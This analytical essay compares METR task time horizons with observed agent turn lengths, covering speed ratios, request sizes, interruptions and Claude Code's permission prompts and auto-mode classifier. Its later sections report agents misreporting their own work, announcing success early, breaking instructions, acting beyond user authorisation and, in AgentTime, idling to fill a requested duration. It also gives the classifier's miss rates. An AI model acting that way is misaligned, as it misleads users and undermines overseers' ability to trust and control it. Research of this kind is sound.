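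A ratio of human time to agent time of about 10 seems a fair central guess for coding tasks that an agent completes. A ratio of 3 is plausible for turns full of waiting or mistakes, and 30 for a fast model that doesn't get stuck. None of these figures is well measured, because nobody has published run times for METR's own tasks alongside the human times.

### Time saved is a different ratio

METR nearly measured the ratio in real work, but it divided by the user's time instead of the agent's. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-4o summarised the agent's work in the longer transcripts. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part. Failed requests, abandoned work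 and time spent setting up agents counted as zero. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent. It measured that time by counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. The results ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

If an agent responds to a single message in 45 seconds with work that would take a person 15 minutes by hand, it is 20 times as fast as the person. METR's method gives a speedup of 1.5, because it counts the 45 seconds as a ten-minute window.

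Concurrency has the opposite effect, because several agents can work in the same window and METR counts the window only once. The staff member with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions the same difficulty in its experiments on developers, many of whom now work on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

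METR treats the range as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became. One reason is that people use agents to do work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member estimated times for eight code changes, and about 47% of the total time was for work that would not have happened without AI. Epoch AI raises a similar objection to its own estimates for the developers of Codex, who would have built less without AI, or built it differently. This matters for measuring productivity but hardly affects a conversion of units, because even a tool that nobody needed would have taken a person some time to build.

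The quality of the time estimates matters more here. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human estimates. They were typically within a factor of two or three, and most were too long, which inflates the result. With errors of that size, the method can distinguish little more than a factor of 10 from a factor of 1 or 100.

AI models have also guessed at the ratio directly, though their guesses may be unreliable. In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a task would take them and how long it would take a skilled professional. Fable 5 guessed that the professional would need about four times as long, and GPT-5.6 Sol guessed about three times. By their guesses, the models were no faster on short tasks and roughly ten times faster on long ones. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable 5 guessed 480 minutes for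 itself and 240,000 for a person, a ratio of 500. In the main study, Sol overestimated its own run times about threefold, so its real advantage may be larger than it guessed, if its guesses about people were more accurate.

### Shorter turns with the same work in them

Faster output and subagents both raise the speed ratio in the formula. Faster output helps less when tool calls take up more of the turn. Claude's fast mode, which produces output 2.5 times as fast, would shorten a 45-second turn with no tool calls to 18 seconds. If tools took up 60% of the turn, it would shorten the turn by only about a quarter.

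Subagents can have a larger effect when a job splits cleanly. If one agent would need 40 minutes and four subagents share the work evenly, the log shows a ten-minute turn, and the speed ratio for that turn is four times as high. Such splits were uncommon among the seven METR staff in January 2026. The heaviest user averaged at least 2.7 agents counting subagents and 2.3 without them, and for the others subagents made almost no difference, so they can't have shortened the typical turn by much.

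Run time can also grow while the work stays the same. In the main experiment of AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on each task for the full length of a stated period. The longest period requested was usually 16 times the shortest. GPT-6 Astra ran about 12 times longer on the longest request than on the shortest, but Fable 5.1 ran only 1.9 times longer. Each model's score was the same for the longest and shortest requests on more than 60% of tasks, and higher for the longest on about a quarter. In 14 of 158 Astra runs with readable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was nearly up.

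### Whose five hours?

METR's contractors are new to each project, so they take longer than its maintainers. Kwa and colleagues took five issues from one of METR's code repositories and gave some of them to contractors as well as to the staff who maintained the code. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes. Across the four comparisons, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

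The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. The easiest issue for maintainers, writing simple comments across ten Python files, took them less than five minutes. A contractor needed 93 minutes, and the models of the time almost never succeeded in about 30 attempts. Contractors often didn't know the tools the project used. The models didn't have that problem, but they handled the wider context of the code poorly.

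So a "five-hour task" might take a developer who knows the code between 17 minutes and an hour. METR designs most of its test tasks to need little background, so the difference is probably smaller for those. The contractors are also likely to be more skilled than the average engineer, which shortens the measured times.

None of this narrows the gap in run time. If the developer needs a tenth of the contractor's time, the agent's speed ratio relative to the developer is also a tenth as large, so the two changes cancel in the formula. An agent that is ten times as fast as a newcomer would be about as fast as this developer, and the five-hour task would still take it 30 minutes. It would be a mistake to combine METR's hours with a ratio based on someone who knows the project, such as the factors of 1.5 to 13 from the transcripts.

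Measuring tasks by how long newcomers take does distort the conversion for very short turns. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. A task that METR rates at 7.5 minutes may therefore contain two to six minutes of actual work. A follow-up request mid-session has much less of this overhead, so a 45-second turn and a 7.5-minute test task match less closely than they appear to in the table.

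### A probability and a percentile

The conversion also doesn't remove a difference unrelated to time. A 50% horizon describes how likely one model is to succeed on tasks of a given size, while the 99.9th percentile of turn length describes how rare long turns are among everything people ask for. If a million beginners joined Claude Code and asked what their error messages meant, the percentile would fall even though the agents were as capable as before. The horizon would stay at five hours even if nobody ever requested a five-hour task.

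A turn's length also does not record whether the work was any good, so a 42-minute turn can be 42 minutes of failure.

No percentile of usage corresponds to a 50% chance of success, and the choice of success threshold can matter as much as the speed ratio. METR's announcement for Opus 4.5, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A 27-minute task takes the agent 2.7 minutes at a speed ratio of 10 and 54 seconds, almost exactly the length of a typical turn, at a ratio of 30.

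### What remains after conversion

Even in tests, agents usually work for minutes rather than hours, and no speed ratio is needed to show this. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks with no time limit, no requested duration and no user to interrupt. The median run took 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These medians are 8 to 17 times as long as the median turn in Claude Code. The tasks include exam questions and office work as well as programming, and the agents ran at maximum reasoning effort, which lengthens runs.

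The gap that remains after applying the speed ratio is the human time for the test task divided by the human work in the turn. The last column uses more recent figures of about 40 hours for the tasks that agents completed by November 2026 and 55 minutes for the 99.9th percentile in SWE-chat.

| Speed ratio | Five-hour task, median turn (45 seconds) | 27-minute task, median turn (45 seconds) | Five-hour task, 42-minute turn | 40-hour task, 55-minute turn |
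|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 400 | 36 | 7 | 44 |
| 3 | 133 | 12 | 2.4 | 15 |
| 10 | 40 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| 30 | 13 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The difference in units could explain the whole gap for the longest turns of early 2026. An agent that works more than about 7 times as fast as a person could finish a five-hour task in a 42-minute turn. By late 2026, the test tasks had grown much faster than the longest turns, so they were still between 1.5 and 15 times as long after conversion. For the typical turn, a five-hour task is between 13 and 133 times as long after conversion, and most likely around 40 times.

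## Do people give agents long tasks?

If agents work ten times as fast as people, the median Claude Code turn of 45 seconds covers about 7.5 minutes of human work. Perhaps people only ask for that much. When a developer asks what a function does or asks for a button to be moved, the agent finishes within a minute or so, however capable the model is.

The logs don't record how long requests would take a person, so for their Codex study, Johnston and colleagues had a language model, gpt-5-mini, read conversations and estimate it. They told the model to count only hands-on work by an experienced person without AI, and to leave out waiting, approvals and builds. The conversations came from a random 0.1% of individual account holders who let OpenAI train on their data.

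The share of active users in this sample who made at least one request that would take a person over an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who made at least one request that would take a person over eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. So people don't seem to ask only for small things.

### Counting users and counting requests

The idea could still be right, because these percentages count users rather than requests. Someone who asks 99 quick questions in a month and assigns one two-hour feature counts fully toward the 70.2%. OpenAI also published a figure for a lower threshold. In May, 80.6% of users made at least one request worth more than 30 minutes, so roughly one in five made no request that large all month.

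Requests worth over an hour could be rare even though 70.2% of users make at least one in a month. Suppose every user makes n requests a month, and each request has the same chance q of being worth over an hour. The chance that a user makes at least one such request is then 1 − (1 − q)^n. If n is 100, which is only a guess, a q of 1.2% is enough to produce the 70.2%.

| Size of request | Users with at least one, December 2025 | Users with at least one, May 2026 | Implied share of requests, December | Implied share of requests, May |
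|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Over 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% | 0.02% | 0.3% |

If users send 20 requests a month instead of 100, the 1.2% share rises to about 6%. It would also be higher if some users constantly hand over big jobs and others never do. But the typical request would reach an hour only if a large group of users sent almost nothing but requests that long, which seems unlikely because about 40% of Codex turns use no tool.

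The same formula helps with the growth. People might have made more requests without making bigger ones, and more requests mean more chances to pass the threshold. To get from 35.4% to 70.2% that way, each user would have had to make 2.8 times as many requests. To get from 2.1% to 25.6%, it would have taken 14 times as many. The first is conceivable over five months, but the second is a stretch, so very large requests probably did become more common. (The mix of users changed too, as non-developers joined faster than developers, and that could push the figures either way.)

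OpenAI describes the thresholds in hours as directional, not exact. Johnston and colleagues checked the judge on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that records how quickly people solve each problem. The judge's estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers, and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. So it can tell big tasks from small ones, at least when the tasks are self-contained puzzles. It also tended to give longer times than those solvers needed, though they are much faster than typical programmers. METR found that GPT-5 also tended to overestimate times, usually within a factor of two or three. If the judge doubles the true time, a task it rates at eight hours would take a person four.

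The size of a request varies with its position in the conversation. In May 2026, the first turn of a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a human over an hour. Any constant error in the judge's time estimates matters less in this comparison because it affects both turns. Johnston and colleagues infer that users ask for the broadest piece of work first and then send narrower refinements. If so, a substantial job appears in the logs as one large request followed by several small ones.

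### What sessions are for, and what prompts are for

In its June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model read each transcript and choose which of nine "work modes" best described its goal. Fixing something broken made up 26% of sessions and building something new 25%. Another 17% went to operating software, such as deploying, configuring or monitoring it, 14% to planning a change or exploring how a system works, and 13% to data analysis and prose documents. Testing code and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines together made up about 5%. Automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code.

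Baumann and colleagues classified individual prompts in SWE-chat, their collection of open-source developers' sessions. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2%. Operations in git, the version-control system, made up 12.6%, and debugging and writing new code made up 12.1% each. The largest group, 31.5%, was "other". The model that classified the prompts saw each one without the surrounding conversation, so it would have had little basis for classifying a reply like "yes, go ahead".

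More than half of sessions are for writing, fixing or testing code, but only about a quarter of prompts ask for new code or a bug fix. These figures come from two datasets with different users and categories, so the comparison is loose. Still, the difference fits what happens inside a session. A developer who sets out to build a feature also sends separate prompts to ask how the old code works, to ask why the agent changed a certain file, and to have it commit the result.

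Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of users of the code editor Cursor. Schulz reports in *The productivity impact of coding agents* that, in a sample of 1,000 users, about 61% of the requests that started a conversation asked the agent to implement code. Most of the others asked for an explanation or a plan.

In 25% of SWE-chat sessions, the person wrote every committed line and used the agent to understand code, debug or run git commands. The agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code in another 41.1% of sessions, and the share of such sessions grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

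Requests within each of these categories can vary in size. Johnston and colleagues note that their "code implementation" category includes both one-line tweaks and entire applications. An agent can nearly always answer a question about code quickly, even when a newcomer would need an afternoon to work it out. Some short turns may therefore do work that would take a person longer than it seems.

### People decide what to do, agents decide how

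A request can also be small because the user keeps part of the job. Anthropic measured this in the same Claude Code sessions by having a model list every meaningful decision and attribute it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

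Suppose a user wants customers to be able to export their invoices. The user decides that the export should be a spreadsheet without cancelled invoices, and that the work is done when a certain test passes. Claude decides where the code goes and how to write it. The job takes several turns if the user makes the planning decisions one at a time, after seeing each result, but it can take just one if the user writes them all down first.

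Claude took more actions per turn when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Even 16 actions is a short run, taking a little over six minutes at the average pace in TraceLab.

Expertise makes a difference of similar size. Anthropic used a model to rate each user's apparent expertise at the task on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The ratings were based on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A prompt in a typical novice session led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one in an expert session led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words.

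Much of that difference comes from who the experts are and what they work on. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale meant 9% more actions. Over four steps that compounds to about 41%, compared with a raw increase of 140%, from 5 actions to 12. The result may also be partly circular, because the rating comes from the same transcripts, and a long, complicated job gives the user more opportunities to look like an expert.

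Still, the direction is interesting because one might expect experts to supervise the agent more closely. Someone who knows what they want seems able to specify more of it in advance, so the agent can do more before it needs the next instruction.

### Why developers cut the work up

Field studies show that developers deliberately split long tasks into smaller pieces for agents. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. Two of the 13 had written plans of 70 or more steps with the agent's help, but neither let it execute more than six steps at once. The median across all 13 was 1.8 steps per prompt. In one prompt, a developer listed the steps for a whole feature, from the data type to the keyboard shortcuts to the display, then told the agent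 to "do just step 1 now".

That developer's task was a complete feature, and the agent had the full description of it, but the developer chose to assign it one part at a time. Anyone who measured the developer's turns would therefore conclude that the tasks were small.

The survey answers suggest why. Huang and colleagues counted how many respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each kind of task they mentioned:

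| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Complex tasks, whatever their size | 3 | 16 |
| Big tasks, whatever their complexity | 1 | 7 |
| Business logic or domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Code that needs no changes or checking | 5 | 23 |

No respondent thought agents were suitable for working completely autonomously. The researchers had found the respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, so they probably liked agents more than most developers did. However, one of the 13 observed developers had used agents to move a project to React, a widely used library for web interfaces, in three days instead of an estimated two weeks, and didn't think anyone had found a bug since.

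An earlier study, *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), compared both ways of handing over work, though not in a controlled experiment. It observed 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to. Some gave the agent the whole issue at once, while others split it into sub-tasks and moved on only when each was right. Developers who split issues used more prompts (11.0 per issue, compared with 7.0) but resolved their issues more often. They were also more likely to read the existing code themselves, which may have helped as much as the splitting did.

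Developers who tried to delegate the whole issue at once still used seven prompts, partly because they didn't tell the agent everything they knew at the start. Kumar and colleagues found that developers included their own knowledge of the project in 49% of prompts asking for a new change and 65% of prompts asking the agent to refine one. People often notice a requirement only when they see code that violates it.

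Both studies limited task size because their sessions lasted about an hour, with a researcher watching. Kumar and colleagues also asked for issues that developers could finish in that time. Their model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes (it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes). Splitting the work was sensible because the model was so weak.

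Engineers with strong reasons to delegate behaved similarly. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of it. Some respondents took that phrase to mean work that needs no checking, and others took it to mean work that needs only a light check. The answers are also coarse. For the matching question about the year ahead, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offers only bands of 20 points, so an engineer who expects to delegate nothing picks the same answer as one who expects to delegate 19%.

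In the interviews, engineers said they gave agents work that was easy to verify, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. They kept high-level design and anything that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. These criteria exclude long tasks more often than short ones, even though none of them is about length, because a day-long task is more likely than a ten-minute one to contain a design decision or a part that is hard to check.

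One engineer said they would probably not bother with Claude for a task of under ten minutes. Another blamed the "cold start problem", meaning that Claude lacks context about the team's code at the start. If this reluctance is common, very small requests should usually come later in a session, as they do in the Codex data, when the agent already has the context and the user needs to type only one more sentence.

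Agents also lead people to do some extra small tasks. The engineers estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. In Anthropic's internal logs, 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were "papercut fixes", improvements that people would normally put off. Some were sizeable, such as tools for visualising performance, but others were as small as a terminal shortcut.

### The nature of the work, or an old habit?

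People who started using agents in early 2025 learned to keep requests small because large ones failed, and they may have kept doing so after the models improved. If so, requests should grow some time after a better model comes out, as people discover what it can do. If requests are small because the work itself consists of small tasks, a better model should have little effect on their size.

The best evidence on this is a second study by Sarkar, done with Cursor. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes how usage changed at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Developers first used the better models for more work of the same complexity, then began giving them more complex tasks after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, low-complexity messages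 grew by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%, mostly in the last six weeks.

Habit could explain the delay. The work at these companies can't have become much more complex in six weeks, but developers could well need that long to find out what a model can do. Melas-Kyriazi also suggests that firms needed time to reorganise their workflows. However, the data don't come from an experiment, and Cursor's product was changing over the same months.

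But low-complexity messages grew too, so the share of complex messages rises slowly. If 10% of messages had been highly complex at the start and the rest simple, growth of 68% in complex messages and 22% in simple ones would raise the complex share to about 13%.

Anthropic saw a similar shift among its own staff earlier. Between February and August 2025, the longest chain of tool calls without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of transcripts about new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. One engineer compared the change to learning to trust Google Maps, at first only on unknown routes and eventually on the daily commute. A respondent to Huang and colleagues said they had needed to break tasks into small pieces only months before, but found the newer models surprisingly good at larger ones.

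The product people use also affects how much they delegate. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared sessions that produced the same kind of output in Claude Code and in its chat and office products. The median chat or office conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, users gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code, and a difference remained when the same class of model did the work. Evidently, a blog post doesn't need 13 rounds, so the work alone can't determine how much people request at once. However, people who write blog posts in a coding tool may be unusually keen to delegate.

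People don't always hand over larger tasks as they gain experience with AI, though. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users brought more demanding tasks, but they iterated more and were less likely to hand over a task outright. They also succeeded more often, by about 3 percentage points when compared with newer users on the same narrow task. Most of this use was ordinary chat, and people who got poor results may have left before the six months were up. Even so, the findings count against the view that people go back and forth with AI less as they gain experience.

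Sarkar's first study found something similar among programmers. More experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and they accepted the agent's edits more often. Schulz suggests that their tasks may be better scoped. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that Sarkar interprets the planning as a sign that developers are moving from typing code to instructing and evaluating agents. Asking for a plan produces a short turn, even when the plan leads to a long one.

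Habit probably explains more about the large requests than about the small ones. Opening requests have grown within months of better models coming out, and there is no sign they have stopped growing. Follow-ups have a different cause, since people ask questions about the code and work out what they want by looking at a first attempt. Only about one turn in nine in TraceLab opens a session, so even if every opening request became a full day's work, the median turn would still be a follow-up and would hardly be longer than it is now.

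## Who stops the agent, and why?

Some turns end before the job is done because the agent asks a question or the user interrupts. The agent may also pause to wait for permission to run a command. If the user says yes, the same turn continues, so the request hardly shortens it. But someone has to be there to answer, so an agent that needs approval every few minutes can't work unattended overnight.

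### What agents ask for, and why users step in

For its February study, Anthropic examined 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns from interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude read each interruption or pause in context and grouped similar reasons. The researchers then merged and renamed some groups by hand.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
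| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other details for a diagnosis | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or committing | 7% |
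| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude's reasons for stopping do not include "finished the task", so the percentages presumably describe only the stops where Claude needed something from the user. The listed reasons cover 92% of those stops but only 68% of the interruptions.

Almost half of Claude's stops (35% plus 13%) concern what the user wants. A more capable model would guess right more often, but only the user knows some of the answers. Another 23% concern access and approval, which the user or employer controls. At least 14% of users' interruptions involve no complaint, because the user had enough help or wanted to take over, and no METR test run can end for either reason.

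Claude also asks more questions on complex tasks, which tend to produce long runs. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but their rate rose less steeply, and Claude asked more often than users interrupted. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moment. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it changes anything, may also affect the result, according to Anthropic.

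### Why two sets of logs disagree

Baumann and colleagues found a different pattern in SWE-chat, the collection of open-source developers' sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. After about 46% of turns, the user's next message pushed back with a correction, a refusal or a report that something didn't work. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that Claude asked so much less often than in Anthropic's study. Newer models probably don't explain the difference, because the rates in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

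A difference in definitions probably explains much of it. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification stop is a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that gives the user a set of options. If they counted only those calls, they missed every question that Claude typed at the end of an ordinary reply, such as whether it should update the tests as well. Anthropic's categories are broader and include requests that Claude can make in a plain sentence, such as for a password or a test result.

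Plans also make it harder to tell who stopped the agent. Claude presents a finished plan through a tool call named ExitPlanMode, which makes up 0.1% of all tool calls in SWE-chat but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. If Claude Code's share of prompts matches its share of sessions, users interrupted about 7,100 of its turns, and 14.7% of those interruptions, or a little over 1,000, came right after a plan. That is about a third of the 2,966 plans in the data. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, which is close enough to suggest that many of these interruptions are rejected plans. In those cases the agent had already stopped to ask for approval, but the stop is logged as the user's.

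The users also differ. The most common type among SWE-chat's early adopters is the one Baumann and colleagues call an "expert nitpicker", who gives precise technical instructions and corrects details without changing the goal. Precise instructions leave an agent less to ask about. Agents also asked questions more often when the user wanted code written, restructured or connected (6.8% of turns) than when the user wanted it explained or tested (2.7%).

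But experience can't explain the interruptions. Anthropic's most experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, and the early adopters in SWE-chat interrupt half that share. The finding that Claude asks more questions as tasks get more complex is therefore more reliable than either estimate of how often it asks.

### What counts as pushback

The 46% figure comes from a small language model that read each conversation up to a given message and labelled that message. Two people who did the same task agreed 94% of the time on whether a message was pushback. The model matched their final labels on 79 of 100 messages. If all its errors were false alarms, the true rate would be about 25%, and if they were all misses, about 67%. Its instructions were to lean towards pushback when a message contained words like "wrong" or "you missed", and to count a user's change of mind as a correction. The figure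 was 41% in an earlier release of the dataset.

A stricter method finds far fewer problems. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, over a quarter of them from SWE-chat, for breakdowns that the developer had visibly objected to. They required direct quotations as evidence for each case and discarded almost half of the candidates in a second check, which left 16,118 cases, or about 0.8 per session. By comparison, if 46% of the roughly 13 prompts in a SWE-chat session contain pushback, that is about six instances per session. The counts aren't equivalent, since one breakdown can draw several complaints and many of the sessions from outside SWE-chat are short. Still, much of the 46% is probably ordinary steering.

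Agents had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these cases, misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported their own work in 23%, for example by announcing success too early. A case can have more than one label. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request. One developer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination and got a page that scrolls forever. A question from the agent would have prevented that. But some developers objected when agents kept asking for confirmation after being told not to.

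About 90% of the cases took extra effort from the developer and reduced their trust in the agent, but did no irreversible damage. Few of the conversations show the problem being solved, and in 91% of those that do, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly.

Pushback comes after a turn has ended, so it can't shorten that turn. But it creates another turn, often a narrow one, which helps explain why short follow-ups are so common.

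### How much do stops shorten a turn?

We can estimate a rough upper limit from TraceLab, the logs of 43 developers. Its turn lengths fit a log-normal curve, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. A log-normal curve with the same median (38 seconds) and 90th percentile (6.4 minutes) as the logs predicts a 99th percentile of 42 minutes, close to the actual 44.

Suppose users interrupt 9% of turns, all of these are in the shorter half, and all would otherwise have run longer than most turns. Without interruptions, the median would rise to the current 59th percentile, or about 58 seconds. If questions and interruptions together cut short 20% of turns, the median without them would rise to the current 70th percentile, or about 98 seconds. Even on these generous assumptions, the typical turn would last less than two minutes.

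If stops limit how long agents work, they do so in the longest turns. When an agent works for an hour, the user has an hour to notice a mistake or lose patience, and complex jobs raise more questions.

### From approving to watching

If people keep agent runs short out of caution, they should relax as they learn what an agent can do. The evidence for this is mixed. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But people also interrupted more with experience, in about 5% of turns at around ten sessions and about 9% later on.

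Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Newcomers check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when it goes wrong. This makes sense because users can refuse a command when the agent prompts them for approval, but once the prompts are off, they can object during the turn only by interrupting. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore be objections that would previously have been counted as refusals.

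Anthropic raises two other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default, and some people may have wanted to turn the prompts off from the start but needed a few weeks to find the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which users of any experience level would interrupt more often.

The two ends of the curve may also represent different people. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had opened about five a day. If heavy users prefer auto-approve from the start, its share rises as lighter users drop out, even if nobody changes their habits. Following the same people over time would show whether their habits change.

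Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder, which is evidence against the idea that people supervise the most demanding work most closely. On Anthropic's API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Even cautious people may supervise complex work less, because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical.

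### Permission prompts and auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code originally asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could write rules that always allowed certain commands, confine the agent to a sandbox cut off from the rest of the machine, or turn off all prompts. They accepted 93% of the prompts they saw.

A later count found that users accepted 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contrasts this with the 39% of plans that users reject. Users evidently object to the direction of the work far more often than to single commands. But even rare refusals add up over a long job. If each prompt independently had a 3% chance of refusal, a job with 20 prompts would have a 46% chance of at least one refusal.

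Many users avoided the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to allow certain shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point run a session that way or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

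*Auto mode* uses a second model, instead of a person, to approve or block the agent's actions. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project without a check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower pass reconsiders what the first one blocked.

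When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 harmless calls to reach twenty false blocks, whereas the old default could stop an agent at its first command.

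The classifier also lets some dangerous actions through. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 10% or as high as 30%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Few people seem to be that careful. In an experiment reported by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks until one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so the experiment probably understates how carefully people protect their own projects. The artificial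 environment is less likely to explain the decline over a session, since it was just as artificial at the start.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, though people who had already chosen another mode could keep it. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work for longer stretches, and that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). However, Anthropic gives no turn lengths, and these customers may already have been the keenest users.

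The median turn length in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable through September, as one would expect if prompts mainly limit how long an agent can work unattended and have little effect on the typical turn. This evidence is weak, because it covers only a few weeks of the new default and many of these developers may have turned off the prompts long before.

### What developers say about trust

In April 2026, 63% of the 1,100 respondents to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to their systems. These results are compatible with the number of Claude Code users who have turned off permission prompts, because a developer can let an agent run any command for two minutes and still watch the screen the whole time.

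The newest large survey is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 answered the question on trust:

| How far respondents trust AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
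| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow counts everyone who expressed some trust in AI and reports a rise from 31% to more than 87% in a year. The comparison is unreliable because the answer options changed. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% of respondents to the 2025 survey distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. Someone who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks could easily have chosen "distrust" in 2025 but would be included in the 87% in 2026.

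The April survey is a better comparison, though its sample is much smaller. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and the share who said the same about security fell from 56% to 44%. Trust seems to have grown, but much less than the headline suggests.

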